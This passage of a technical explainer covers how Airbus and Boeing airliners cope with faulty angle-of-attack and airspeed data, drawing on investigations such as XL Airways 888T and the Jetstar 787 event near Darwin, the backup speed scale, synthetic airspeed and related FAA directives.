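2. The spike ends, and vane 1's value returns to normal.
3. The 1.2 seconds run out, and the computers go back to using the current value.
4. If a second spike arrives at that moment, it goes into the calculation as a real angle of attack.

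A single spike was harmless, as were repeated spikes at most other intervals. The ATSB called the filter very effective in general and knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had made an A330 or A340 pitch down. When Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992, reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests did not reveal the flaw. The engineers had not fully considered what would happen if one unit sent spikes repeatedly.

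An A330's units normally check themselves and flag bad data as invalid so that other computers ignore it. This unit's processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The unit flagged its inertial data as faulty but sent out its air data, including the false angles, as valid, because none of its self-tests could detect this kind of error. The ATSB never established what triggered the error. The unit's manufacturer agreed to improve the self-tests, and Airbus redesigned how the flight control computers process angle of attack.

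The flaw was in the logic that combined the sensor readings, so the remedy was much simpler than the one for frozen vanes. Two correct values were always available, and better software could use them.

### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

Unlike the Lufthansa and Qantas crews, the crew of an XL Airways Germany A320 did not know that something was wrong until they needed the protection. This happened on 27 November 2008, during a flight to check the aircraft's systems before its return to Air New Zealand.

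Three days earlier, workers at Perpignan had rinsed dust off the aircraft with high-pressure water. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report, they had probably not masked the angle-of-attack sensors properly, and water got into at least two of them. The vanes are heated but the inside of the sensor is not, so at about 32,000 feet the water froze on the bearings and locked vanes 1 and 2 at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruise. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* confirms that the two vanes did not move again.

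About an hour into the flight, the crew began checking whether the low-speed protection worked. In this check, the pilot slows the aircraft by about one knot per second and pulls the stick back until the protection takes over. Airbus's manual for these checks required at least 10,000 feet, a briefing on the speeds at which the protection should act, and an agreed way to stop the check if it did not. Air traffic control had refused the crew's earlier requests for manoeuvres, and the crew began the check late, at about 4,000 feet, on the approach to Perpignan. When the captain asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot told him only to pull back until the full-thrust function came on.

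The angle-of-attack protection never came on. The captain had the stick fully back and the real angle of attack was rising towards the stall, but the first two vanes still indicated a cruise angle. The third vane was moving freely, but if the A320's computers used the same logic as the A321's, they ignored it or rejected it as the outlier.

The protection would also normally have stopped the automatic trim at AlphaProt. Without it, the trim kept running and moved the horizontal tail to its full nose-up position. The stall warning, triggered by the third vane, did not sound until the airspeed was 99 knots and the nose was 18.6 degrees up.

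That was very late. On the A330 in normal law, according to the ATSB, the stall warning doesn't sound until the angle of attack reaches 23 degrees, to prevent needless warnings. The designers presumably expected the protection to act first. If the A320's warning followed the same reasoning, it was a backup that relied on the protection that had failed.

The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, but the thrust from the engines below the wing and the tail's trim setting both pushed the nose up. As the aircraft rolled and pitched violently, its airspeed readings diverged, and the computers registered a failure of all three air data sources. They changed to direct law, which turned off the automatic trim and left the tail's setting unchanged. A message to trim by hand appeared, but the captain didn't do so. The nose rose to 52 degrees above the horizon, the speed fell to 40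 knots and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all seven people on board. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

The BEA also criticised the pilots' lack of training for such flights and their poor coordination. If they had been high enough and had followed a rule such as "recover if nothing has happened by 120 knots", they might well have discovered the fault and survived.

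### The same fault with opposite effects

The vanes on the Lufthansa and XL Airways aircraft froze at almost the same angles. Their effects differed because one aircraft was speeding up and the other was slowing down. In slow flight at low altitude AlphaProt is much higher than in a fast climb, and a reading of 4 degrees can never reach it. There are four possible combinations:

| | Frozen reading below AlphaProt | Frozen reading above AlphaProt |
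|---|---|---|
| Real angle below AlphaProt | No effect, and no sign of a fault | Nose pushed down for no reason (Lufthansa) |
| Real angle above AlphaProt | No protection in a real approach to a stall (XL Airways) | Nose pushed down, as it should be, but by luck |

A flight can move between these states even if the fault doesn't change. The Lufthansa aircraft spent several minutes in the top left state before AlphaProt fell to the angle-of-attack reading. If the crew had slowed towards a stall in those minutes, they would have had no protection either.

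A protection that activates wrongly can injure people or lead to loss of control, but the crew can notice it and respond using a procedure. When a protection is lost without warning, the aircraft flies normally and the crew may not discover the loss until they rely on the protection. In this respect it is worse than an ordinary reversion to alternate law, which comes with a message that protections are lost. The XL Airways crew were in normal law and had good reason to think the protections would prevent a stall.

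The 2014 procedure does little to help when a protection silently fails to activate, because its cues are all signs that the protection is acting or about to act. Dealing with that failure requires sensors that don't freeze or computers that detect when they have.

### New sensors and new software

Investigations found that some sensors made by UTC Aerospace Systems (UTAS, formerly Goodrich), and some older Sextant/Thomson ones, were more vulnerable to adverse conditions than a newer Thales design. The Lufthansa aircraft had three of the UTAS sensors, but BFU reports that an examination at the manufacturer found no dirt, damage or defect to explain the blockage. A 2017 FAA directive, following a European one from 2015, required Thales sensors in the captain's and first officer's positions.

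The FAA allowed one of the UTAS models to stay in the standby position but doesn't give a reason. Mixing two designs may help, since they are less likely to freeze at the same moment and angle.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016) required new software for the computers that control the A320 family's elevators and ailerons, with better monitoring to detect blocked vanes, including several blocked at once. Operators had to install it within 5 or 10 months, depending on the model, on aircraft with UTAS sensors in all three positions, and within 25 months on the others.

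The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) then required another version of the software with improved monitoring, again citing reports of multiple blocked vanes. The work cost up to $8,225 per aircraft, compared with about $85 to add the emergency procedure to the manual. The US pilots' union ALPA asked the FAA to give A320s the same 24-month limit as the other models, arguing that the danger was no less severe on the A320s. The FAA kept the limit at 36 months, relying on EASA's assessment of the risk across the fleet. US airlines had until March 2022 to update their A320s, more than seven years after the Lufthansa flight.

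## The Airbus backup speed scale based on angle of attack

Angle-of-attack vanes can freeze, but they don't use pitot pressure, so they often keep working when the pitot probes fail. The backup speed scale (BUSS), which Airbus introduced in 2006, replaces the airspeed scale with coloured bands based on angle of attack, and the crew fly to stay in the green band. To display it, they have to switch off all three air data references (ADRs). Doing so is reasonable when the probes stay blocked, but it is a bad choice when the blockage is about to clear.

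### Why angle of attack can replace airspeed

Angle of attack shows directly how close the wing is to stalling, whatever the aircraft's weight and load factor. For a given flap setting and air density,

CL/CLmax = n (Vs/V)²

where CL is the lift coefficient the wing needs, CLmax is the most it can produce, n is the load factor, V is speed and Vs is the stalling speed in level flight. At 1.3 times the stalling speed, the wing is using 59% of its maximum. If the pilot banks 30 degrees and holds height and speed, it uses 68%. The airspeed reading doesn't change, but the angle of attack goes up.

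Weight affects the stalling speed in the same way. The A330 that left Brisbane in 2018 with covers on its pitot probes landed at 211.5 tonnes, above its maximum landing weight of 187 tonnes. Its stalling speed was therefore about 6% higher than at the maximum landing weight, but the stalling angle was the same.

Angle of attack is less useful for the upper speed limits. The maximum speed for each flap setting is a fixed number of knots, and a heavy aircraft flies at that speed at a larger angle of attack than a light one. A scale that adjusts only for flap setting can therefore only approximate this limit.

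### What the crew see and what they lose

The scale appears on both pilots' main displays. The pilots adjust pitch and thrust to stay in the green band, where the aircraft has normal margins to the stall and to its maximum speeds. The amber bands on either side are acceptable for a short time, and the red bands beyond them mean the aircraft is too slow or too fast. In Kingsley-Jones's 2006 report on the launch for Flight International, an Airbus vice-president described the logic as simply "fly the green". On the approach, the crew fly to a marker on the scale.

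Switching off the ADRs also replaces pressure altitude with GPS altitude, which is less precise and isn't what other aircraft use. If the air below is 10 °C warmer than standard, an aircraft whose altimeter reads 35,000 feet is about 1,400 feet higher than that.

The crew lose the autopilot and the automatic control of cabin pressure. They have to lower the landing gear by gravity, and on the A330 they then can't close the main gear doors or steer the nosewheel after landing. The flight controls are in alternate law, except on some A320s, where according to the FAA they are in direct law while the flaps are up. The crew must not use the speedbrakes, because these change the relation between angle of attack and speed and make the scale wrong.

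### Activating the scale

ATSB's *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022), the final report on the Brisbane flight, sets out the procedure:

1. If the flight path may be unsafe, the crew turn off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors and set a pitch and thrust from memory. Just after take-off this is 15 degrees nose-up with full thrust. It drops to 10 degrees with climb thrust, then to 5 degrees above 10,000 feet.
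2. They level off at a safe height and compare the speeds to find the faulty ADRs. The computers reject a speed that differs from the median by more than 16 knots for 10 seconds, but two matching errors can pass this test.
3. If they find a reliable ADR, they fly with it.
4. If they can't tell which ADRs are wrong, or all of them are, and the aircraft is below 25,000 feet, they switch off all three and the scale appears.

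The switches stop the displays and flight controls from using the ADRs' data, but they don't stop the ADRs themselves. Once the crew has switched the ADRs off, there is no procedure for switching them back on before landing.

In Brisbane the crew switched the displays between sources and concluded that all three ADRs had failed. Before turning them off, the pilots swapped roles so that the first officer, who knew the A330 better, could carry out the procedure while the captain flew. The scale appeared 12 minutes after take-off, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later. The gear doors scraped the runway, and a tug had to tow the aircraft in.

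ATSB found the scale highly effective in reducing the crew's workload. The conditions were kind, though. It was a clear night with light winds, controllers read out the aircraft's ground speed and gave it a 2,000-foot band of altitudes to itself, and both pilots had used the scale in a simulator earlier that year. Even so, the aircraft probably exceeded its flap limit by up to 5 knots during the descent, with the scale on. That may reflect the weakness of angle of attack at the fast end, or the pilots may just have strayed out of the green. (They had probably exceeded the limit by up to 14 knots in the climb, before they had the scale.)

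### Sending the angle through the inertial references

On the older equipment, switching off all three ADRs would have cut off the vane data that a backup scale needs. Barthe explains that the scale was therefore introduced with the newer air data and inertial units, which send the angle of attack through their inertial part.

In Brisbane, the new inertial route probably had the second benefit of avoiding the 60-knot cut-off. With covers on the probes, all three measured speeds were below that cut-off at lift-off, so the computers rejected angles from vanes that were working. The stall warning works while the scale is on, which suggests that the cut-off does not apply to the inertial route.

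### The older pitch-and-thrust tables

Without the scale, crews who can't find a reliable airspeed keep one ADR on and fly by tables in their handbook. The tables give a pitch angle and an engine fan speed for climb, cruise, descent and approach, depending on weight, altitude and flap setting. In the forum thread *BUSS FL250*, a pilot who flew the A319, A320 and A321 describes tables with entries for 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 35,000 and 40,000 feet. Crews had to interpolate between these altitudes.

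The table of pitch and thrust settings works because an aircraft with a fixed pitch and thrust settles at a predictable speed. In level flight with the wings level, pitch and angle of attack are equal, so the table indirectly sets the same angle that the scale measures. But when the aircraft is sinking, a pilot who looks only at the pitch can miss a large angle of attack that the scale will show.

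| | Pitch-and-thrust tables | Backup speed scale |
|---|---|---|
| ADRs switched off | two | all three |
| What the crew follow | set values for weight, altitude and flaps | a measured angle of attack |
| Altitude display | pressure altitude from the remaining ADR | GPS altitude |
| In strong turbulence | targets stay the same | the angle swings with each gust |
| Above 25,000 feet | available | not for use |
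| Main weakness | lookup work, and no direct check on the result | depends on the vanes |

Crews still need the tables even when they have the scale. They also need the memorised pitch and thrust settings until they have finished troubleshooting. In Brisbane, the first officer read out values from the handbook during the approach, although the scale was the main speed reference.

### Why crews use it only below 25,000 feet

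High-altitude icing usually clears too soon for the scale to be worth using. It disturbed the airspeeds for about a minute on flight 447, and for less than three and a half minutes at a time in BEA's 13 earlier cases. Descending from 35,000 to 25,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute takes five minutes, by which time the probes would probably have recovered. A pilot in *BUSS FL250* gives this quick recovery as the reason for the 25,000-foot limit and thinks the scale should work at any altitude.

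If a crew switched off all three ADRs in cruise because of a minute of bad airspeed, they would have no airspeed for the rest of the flight. They would also have to land with the other losses, even if every probe had recovered long before. Airbus has since changed the design for this reason. According to Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, most pitot freezing is temporary, so crews can switch off the newer numerical backup speed and return to the ADRs. Airbus' *A320 family Digest of available enhancements* (2026) lists this display among the upgrades for the A320 family.

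Aerodynamics may be another reason for the limit. In cruise, each degree of angle of attack corresponds to about five times as many knots as on approach, so a half-degree error puts the speed off by 12 or 13 knots rather than 2 or 3. At high speed, the stalling angle also depends on the Mach number, which is unavailable once the ADRs are off.

The sources disagree about how the 25,000-foot limit works. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2017-0257R1* (2018) describes the scale as disconnected above that height. But a copy of Airbus's manual text on a pilots' forum, *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC*, instructs crews above 25,000 feet to keep one ADR on to prevent the scale from appearing, which would be unnecessary if the scale disconnected by itself. EASA's replacement text of August 2018 keeps the limit but drops the remark about disconnection, so crews probably have to observe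 the limit themselves on at least some aircraft.

### The 2018 directives on frozen vanes

The scale doesn't depend on the pitot probes, but the angle-of-attack vanes it uses are exposed to the same weather. In February 2018 the FAA issued a directive for the A320 family because the scale could be wrong if ice affected two vanes at once. The agency considered this urgent enough to skip the usual public comment. The directive covered 1,180 US aircraft and required a new page in the flight manual, at a cost of about $85 per aircraft. Airbus had already put the procedure in its own manual in March 2017.

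Under the added instruction, if the scale doesn't react when the pilot moves the stick forward or back, the crew must disregard it and fly by pitch and thrust. This test is sensible because a real change in angle of attack should move the reading unless the vanes are frozen. But the reading also stays nearly steady when a pilot is flying the green well. If the vanes freeze at an angle within the green band, the display looks normal until the pilot changes pitch enough to reveal the fault.

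Two vanes very rarely freeze together in ordinary service. Airbus knows of only one case in more than 300 million flight hours in which blocked vanes wrongly triggered the protection on aircraft with the original flat mounting plates. It involved a Lufthansa A321 in 2014. That count excludes vanes that froze without triggering the protection. It is also a poor guide to the flights on which a crew would need the scale, because weather severe enough to block several pitot probes may be much more likely to freeze the vanes than average weather.

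The FAA replaced the directive in October 2018, raising the number of aircraft covered to 1,250. Europe's first version had mistakenly included aircraft without the scale, so some airlines may have added a procedure for a display their aircraft didn't have. The new directive required those airlines to remove the procedure.

### Which aircraft had it, and when

Airbus developed the scale after cases on the A330 and A340 in which the aircraft couldn't isolate the faulty air data. Kingsley-Jones reported in 2006 that new A330s and A340s would get it later that year, and that Airbus planned to make it standard on the A380 and A350. According to the ATSB, it became an option on the A330 and A340 in 2006 and on the A320 family in 2007, and was standard on the A380. In 2010 it reportedly cost about €300,000 per aircraft.

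Some later accounts, including *A New Interface To Cope With Unreliable Airspeed Indications* by Fabre, Braca and colleagues, wrongly state that Airbus developed the scale in reaction to the loss of flight 447 in June 2009. Airbus had already offered it for about three years by then, and Barthe had described it in the company's safety magazine in December 2007. Air France hadn't bought it for most of its fleet. According to a December 2014 post in the forum thread *AF 447 Thread No. 12*, the airline still had the scale only on its A380s.

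The backup speed scale probably wouldn't have saved Air France flight 447. The aircraft stalled far above the scale's 25,000-foot limit, and the pilots never started the procedure that leads to it. An angle-of-attack display that was always on might have helped more, since the backup scale appears only after the crew have recognised the problem and worked through the procedure.

### A rival display from human-factors researchers

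Fabre and colleagues, from the French aerospace school ISAE-Supaero and Air France, make a stronger case when they criticise the design. They object that crews can't use the scale at high altitude, that EASA recommends the tables in strong turbulence, and that two frozen vanes can make the scale wrong. They propose showing the tables' pitch and thrust values on the pilot's main display, next to a copy of the thrust gauge, with the airspeed scale crossed out.

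Twenty-two pilots tested the new display in a simplified A320 simulator. In each flight, birds destroyed all the pitot probes just after take-off, and the pilot had to return and land. Every pilot flew once with the display and once without it, and half of them used it first. With the display, the average workload score fell from 47 to 32, and pilots spent 1% of their time looking at the central screen instead of 5%. But they didn't hold their speed significantly better. It varied by about 9 knots with the display and 10 without.

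The comparison flights used standard instruments without the backup scale, so the experiment can't show whether the proposed display or the backup scale is better. The experimenter also told the pilots at once that the probes were gone and gave them the pitch and thrust values, so they didn't have to diagnose the failure, which real crews have found very hard. The proposed display also needs a correct weight and flap setting, and it doesn't measure whether the wing is close to stalling.

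## Calculating airspeed without a pitot probe: the Boeing 787

The Airbus backup scale shows angle of attack as coloured bands, but pilots' speed limits, approach speeds and checklists are in knots. A computer that also has the aircraft's weight and load factor can convert the angle into knots without using pitot pressure. The result is a synthetic airspeed. Boeing built one into the 787, which calculates it during flight and compares it with the airspeed from the probes. (Airbus later developed a numerical version of its own.)

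The comparison can expose a fault that affects all three probes at once, but the autopilot or the protections may still stop working, as happened on a Jetstar flight in December 2015.

### From lift to airspeed

The wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight W times its load factor n. It also equals dynamic pressure times the wing area S and the lift coefficient CL. If V is equivalent airspeed and ρ0 is standard sea-level air density (1.225 kg/m³), then

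nW = ½ρ0·V²·S·CL

and therefore

V = √(2nW / (ρ0·S·CL))

Accelerometers measure n, and the wing area is fixed. The lift coefficient comes mainly from the angle of attack. *Alternative method to determine the air mass state of an aircraft* (2017), a patent that began as a Boeing application published in 2010, uses a straight-line model:

CL = CL0 + ΔCL + a·α

Here α is the angle of attack, CL0 is the lift coefficient when α is zero, ΔCL is the contribution of the flaps and other moving surfaces, and a is how much the lift coefficient rises per degree of α.

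At high speed the coefficient also depends on Mach number, which itself depends on the speed being calculated. A patent owned by Textron Innovations describes a method that starts with a Mach number, uses it to find the lift coefficient and then calculates a speed. The method can repeat these steps with the Mach number for that speed until the calculated speed barely changes.

Suppose an aircraft the size of an A330 weighs 205 tonnes, has a wing area of 362 square metres and is cruising level at 35,000 feet:

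1. The load factor is 1, so the lift equals the weight, 2.01 million newtons.
2. At the measured angle of attack, the lift coefficient is 0.52.
3. Dividing the lift by the wing area and the lift coefficient gives a dynamic pressure of 107 hPa. The equivalent airspeed is therefore 257 knots.
4. Static pressure at this height is 238 hPa, so the Mach number is √(107 / (0.7 × 238)), or 0.80.
5. At Mach 0.80 the impact pressure is 125 hPa, which gives a calibrated airspeed of 272 knots.

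The last step gives the impact pressure that an unblocked pitot probe would have measured. In the Boeing patent, the computer can also estimate static pressure from GPS altitude instead of using the static ports. GPS altitude can differ from pressure altitude by 2,000 feet or more, but an error of 1,000 feet changes the calibrated airspeed in the example by only about a knot.

### What a small error in angle or weight does

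The table shows how errors change the calculated speed in the cruise example and on an approach at 180 tonnes and 140 knots, where the lift coefficient is about 1.53. The calculations use a rise in the coefficient of 0.1 per degree of angle of attack, a typical value for an airliner's wing.

| Error | Change in calculated speed, cruise | Change in calculated speed, approach |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack 1° too high | −22 kt | −4 kt |
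| Angle of attack 1° too low | +29 kt | +5 kt |
| Weight 1% too high | +1.3 kt | +0.7 kt |
| Weight 15% too high | +19 kt | +10 kt |

An error of one degree in angle of attack therefore changes the calculated airspeed by about 25 knots in cruise and 5 knots on approach, which matches BEA's figures for the A330. A degree adds 0.1 to the lift coefficient in both cases, but 0.1 is a fifth of the coefficient in cruise and a fifteenth on approach. For a given weight, the error in knots grows with the cube of the speed.

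Near the stall, an angle of attack reading that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes the calculated speed too high and a pilot might slow down.

Weight matters less because speed depends on its square root, so a 1% error in weight shifts the calculated speed by about half a percent. A 1% error in load factor has the same effect.

According to the Boeing patent, the synthetic airspeed is accurate to within about 5 knots, 95% of the time, over the normal operating envelope. That accuracy is hard to achieve in cruise, where an error of 0.2 degrees would be enough to make the airspeed wrong by 5 knots.

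Boeing allows for synthetic airspeed's weakness at high speed by lowering the maximum speeds shown on the displays when they are using it, according to SmartCockpit's *boeing 787 flight instruments*, a quiz for pilots. The normal limits are 360 knots and Mach 0.90. According to the quiz, the synthetic airspeed reading can also vary when the crew manoeuvre, move the flaps or use the speedbrakes.

### Getting the weight right

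The 787 takes its weight from the flight management computer and validates it after take-off, according to *Introducing the 787*, a presentation by Boeing's chief engineer for air safety investigation (Dodt, 2011). The Boeing patent describes how such a system could work. The flight management computer adds the measured fuel weight to the weight of the loaded aircraft without fuel, which a dispatcher enters. The dispatcher can enter the wrong weight, so the system needs an independent estimate of the aircraft's weight.

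The 787 estimates its mass early in the take-off roll, when acceleration is near its peak and drag is still low. By Newton's second law, the mass equals the net thrust divided by the acceleration. For example, if thrust exceeds drag and friction by 500 kilonewtons and the aircraft accelerates at 2.4 metres per second squared, its mass is about 208 tonnes.

The patent suggests rejecting the entered weight if the two figures differ by more than about 15% of their average. If a dispatcher typed 105 tonnes instead of 205, the check would easily catch it. But it would miss an entry of 225 tonnes, which would add about 12 knots to the synthetic airspeed in cruise.

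The patent also describes a way to refine the weight estimate in flight. Inertial sensors give the pitch angle and the angle of the flight path, and the difference between them, adjusted for bank, is the angle of attack in still air. Rising and sinking air cause errors in this figure, but they largely average out over a long period. The computer also calculates the angle of attack the wing would need to support the estimated weight at the dynamic pressure measured by the probes. If this angle stays below the inertial one, the estimated weight is probably too low, so the computer slowly raises it.

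The adjustment has a time constant of about 1,000 seconds, so gusts don't disturb the estimate. If the entered weight fails the runway check, the computer starts from 90% of the maximum take-off weight and makes the comparison of speeds and angles less sensitive until the estimate is right. The patent allows a few minutes for this, but removing 95% of an error at that time constant would take about 50 minutes.

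A bigger drawback is that the refined weight depends on the pitot probes. If their pressure drifted down slowly, the computer could reduce its weight estimate to match, and the synthetic pressure would follow the false one. The patent therefore limits the weight estimate's rate of change to about 20% more than the fastest rate at which the aircraft could burn and jettison fuel. If that limit were 2 tonnes per minute, a blockage lasting a minute could change the weight in the example by at most 1%, and the speed by half a percent.

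The patent avoids the problem in the airspeed shown to pilots by using the weight from the flight management computer instead of the refined weight. However, any error in that weight or in the lift model remains in the displayed speed.

### Two speeds on one aircraft

The 787 has three independent pitot-static systems. Its computers compare the systems' readings and produce one voted airspeed, which both pilots normally see. Dodt contrasts this with Boeing models before the 777, which had separate air data for each pilot and left the crew to decide which source was wrong.

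With voting, the crew doesn't have to make that decision when one probe fails. But if ice blocks most of the probes, both pilots can see the same false speed, with no disagreement between their displays to alert them. In the forum thread *787 "unrealistic airspeed" AD*, one pilot preferred the older arrangement for this reason. Another replied that the computers pick the data that pilots would normally pick.

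The synthetic airspeed provides the missing second value for comparison. Boeing calls it AOA speed, after angle of attack, and Dodt writes that the algorithm came from work on better stall protection. The algorithm uses angle of attack from two vanes and from inertial data. If the vanes disagree, the inertial data can presumably help the computers determine which is right.

What the crew see depends on the kind of fault:

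| Voted airspeed | Response |
|---|---|
| Valid and close to AOA speed | The displays show the voted airspeed |
| Valid but far from AOA speed | The crew get an "airspeed unreliable" alert and the autopilot disconnects |
| Not valid | The displays switch to AOA speed automatically |

A pilot in the forum thread says the displays do not switch automatically when the two speeds merely disagree. This fits SmartCockpit's description, in which pilots can also select the alternative source by hand. It also fits a Boeing bulletin copied in the thread, which describes one event where a display switched to AOA speed and another where the crew got the alert.

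It makes sense to leave the choice to the crew in the second case because comparing two speeds can't show which one is wrong. The AOA speed may be wrong because of a damaged sensor. Boeing's *787 Angle Of Attack Sensor* (2014) warned airports that a boarding bridge could damage the left sensor, which is close to the forward door. The crew can work out which speed is wrong from the tables of pitch and thrust, which don't depend on either speed.

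### The flight north of Darwin

The Jetstar 787 was carrying 302 people halfway through an eight-hour flight from Melbourne to Singapore when its probes iced up. The recordings in ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017) show that the voted airspeed fell far below the AOA speed during the 17 seconds of erratic readings. Twice, for more than a tenth of a second, it was so low that the computers treated it as missing.

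Within five seconds of the two speeds diverging, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls reverted from normal to secondary mode. The captain took over, and the crew set pitch and thrust from the table. By the time they had compared the airspeed readings with the table, everything seemed normal again.

The flight controls reverted to secondary mode, which has no autopilot or envelope protection. The aircraft also loses automatic speedbrakes, tail strike protection and several functions that smooth or balance the controls in this mode, and the elevators and rudder are more sensitive at some speeds. In these conditions the reversion latched, so the crew could regain normal mode only on the ground. They jettisoned fuel to reach the maximum landing weight and landed manually at Darwin without trouble.

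The computers could recognise the false reading from the AOA speed, but the test for secondary mode used only the voted airspeed. A brief fault therefore left the crew without the autopilot for the rest of the flight, whereas an A330 crew could usually re-engage theirs once the probes had recovered.

The ATSB describes two earlier reversions in which weather was also the likely cause. In March 2014, a 787's voted airspeed fell below 30 knots for a quarter of a second on a flight to Komatsu, Japan. Four minutes later the crew followed a published procedure, switched the primary flight computers off and on again, and regained normal mode. In May 2015, another 787 stayed in secondary mode until it landed at its destination. The ATSB doesn't explain why the first crew could reset the computers in flight when the Jetstar crew could not.

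Treating a reading below 30 knots as missing is reasonable, because 30 knots corresponds to an impact pressure of about 1.5 hPa, roughly a hundredth of the normal value in cruise. But if a partial blockage produced a wrong but plausible reading, the computers would need the AOA speed to detect the error.

After the Darwin event, Boeing changed the software so that airspeed has to be missing for longer before the flight controls revert. This should prevent some needless reversions, but it doesn't make AOA speed a substitute for the voted airspeed. In its patent, Boeing had proposed that the control laws could use alternative air data when the main data were invalid. According to SmartCockpit, however, the 787 uses simplified control laws when it displays AOA speed because of an air data fault.

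### The directive on sudden nose-down inputs

The first few seconds of these events, before any alert, may be the most dangerous. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) cites three reports of 787s whose displayed airspeed suddenly fell far below their actual airspeed. The likely causes were large amounts of water in the probes, or ice in two or three of them at once. In one case, the pilot overrode the autopilot while it was still engaged and pushed the nose down significantly.

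Pushing the nose down is the natural response to a real loss of speed, but at high speed it could overload the structure. The Boeing bulletin in *787 "unrealistic airspeed" AD* explains how the aircraft can make the push worse. The pilot first pushes against the autopilot, and when the force disconnects it, the nose-down command takes effect suddenly. The flight controls also make the column lighter at low indicated airspeeds, so the pilot's push moves it further than intended. The bulletin mentions readings below 50 knots. If the real speed is 272 knots, the dynamic pressure is about 30 times what it would be at 50 knots.

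The FAA thought the risk urgent enough to skip the usual public comment. Its directive gave airlines 15 days from 14 April 2016 to add a procedure called "Airspeed Drop" to their flight manuals. If the airspeed drops suddenly and unrealistically, the crew must not make large, abrupt column inputs. They should fly with normal pitch and power, and disconnect the autopilot before taking over by hand. The directive applied to 43 US aircraft and cost $85 for each. The Jetstar crew had flown this way four months before the directive took effect.

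It is hard to tell whether a drop in airspeed is unrealistic. A pilot in the forum thread described real losses of airspeed near jet streams, thought it odd to ignore them, and preferred to lower the nose first and diagnose afterwards. The objection is fair for a modest drop, since a gust from behind can bring an aircraft closer to a stall. It is much weaker when the speed falls to 50 knots in a few seconds while pitch and thrust stay normal.

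AOA speed can help distinguish a real loss of airspeed from blocked probes. When a gust from behind reduces the real airspeed, lift falls and the accelerometers record a lower load factor, so the calculated speed falls too. When ice blocks the probes, lift doesn't change and the AOA speed stays the same. But a monitor has to wait long enough to avoid false alarms, and the pilot may react during that wait. The crew therefore still needed a procedure, even though the aircraft had a second source of airspeed.

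Boeing then changed the software to limit how quickly the column becomes lighter after a drop in airspeed. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) proposed requiring the new flight control software and ending the requirement for the procedure. Boeing had recommended installing the software within 12 months, but the FAA proposed six, partly because it also dealt with unrelated faults. The final rule made the software mandatory and ended the requirement for the manual procedure, which airlines had relied on for about four years.

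### Errors that can reach both speeds

Ice in the pitot probes makes the voted airspeed wrong, and a mistaken weight makes the AOA speed wrong. Comparing the two speeds should reveal either error if it is large enough, but it is less useful against faults that affect both.

Corrections to the raw measurements can make the calculation partly dependent on the pitot probes. A later Boeing patent, *Flight control system for determining estimated dynamic pressure* (Li, Rupnik and colleagues, 2021), uses total pressure along with the raw vane reading to determine the angle of attack. A blocked probe could therefore slightly distort the angle used to check it. The same can happen if the lift model takes its Mach number from the probes.

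The airspeed calculated from pressure can also depend on angle of attack, because the pressure around the fuselage changes with that angle. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* notes that a wrong angle of attack can affect the calculated airspeed and altitude. A faulty vane could therefore shift both the pressure-based airspeed and the AOA speed, though it would usually shift the AOA speed much more.

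The vanes and probes are also exposed to the same weather, and both are on the nose of the aircraft. Dodt lists damage to the radome, the nose cone that covers the radar, among the faults that can affect all the pitot-static sensors. Such damage could also disturb the air around the vanes. The two speeds are unlikely to be wrong by exactly the same amount, but the alert won't trigger if the difference between them is small enough.

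Both speeds also depend on computers. In its 2020 proposal, the FAA cited an earlier fault that could make all three of the 787's flight control modules reset at once if they had been on continuously for 22 days, so airlines had to restart them at least every 21 days. The modules' software includes an air data function, so a simultaneous reset might interrupt both speeds even if the sensors were working.

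Neither the measured nor the calculated speed is reliable in a deep stall. The pitot probes read too low, as they did on flight 447, and in the straight-line lift model, lift keeps increasing past the critical angle. At an angle of attack of 40 degrees, the model in the worked example would give a lift coefficient of about 4, several times what a stalled wing produces, so the calculated speed would be far too low as well. The system in the Boeing patent therefore turns off the comparison when the angle of attack approaches the stall.

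## Keeping the autopilot and some protections after air data is lost

The 787 that iced up north of Darwin had a second source of airspeed, but its crew still lost the autopilot for the rest of the flight. Airbus uses a second source to keep the autopilot connected while the measured speeds fail, so that pilots lose the aircraft's functions in steps rather than all at once.

The A350 was the first Airbus to work this way. Airbus (2023) explains that the autopilot on earlier types hands control back to the pilots when sensors fail, whereas the A350's can compensate for some failures and stay engaged. Airbus (2018) announced that it was developing upgrades to give the A320, A330 and A380 similar capabilities.

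### Five speed sources on the A350

The A350 has three air data references (ADRs), a standby instrument with its own pitot probe, and a backup speed that it calculates without pitot pressure. BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025) describes how the flight control computers choose among these five sources. They compare each source with a reference value, calculated from the sources they classify as valid, and reject any that deviates too far. The permitted deviation depends on the situation. When the computers reject a source, the pilots' displays automatically switch to another.

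If a rejected source's readings look normal again, the computers can use it for both the displays and the control laws. On the A330, by contrast, the flight controls usually stay in alternate law for the rest of the flight.

On the A350, the number of valid air data sources determines the control law. With three or more, the aircraft stays in normal law. With two, it changes to alternate law, but the autopilot and autothrust remain available. The protections also still work, perhaps less effectively, although the displays show them as lost. If only the backup speed is left, the aircraft goes into direct law and loses the protections, the autopilot and the autothrust.

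The A350 calculates its backup speed from angle of attack and weight at low Mach numbers, and from static pressure sensors in the engines at high Mach numbers. BEA doesn't explain this division, but it makes sense because a speed based on angle of attack is much less accurate in cruise than on approach. Airbus says an engine is also less sensitive to debris than a pitot tube. The engine-based speed is reliable only when the fan is turning at 40% or more of its rated speed, presumably because a slower fan draws in too little air.

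### The digital backup speed on older types

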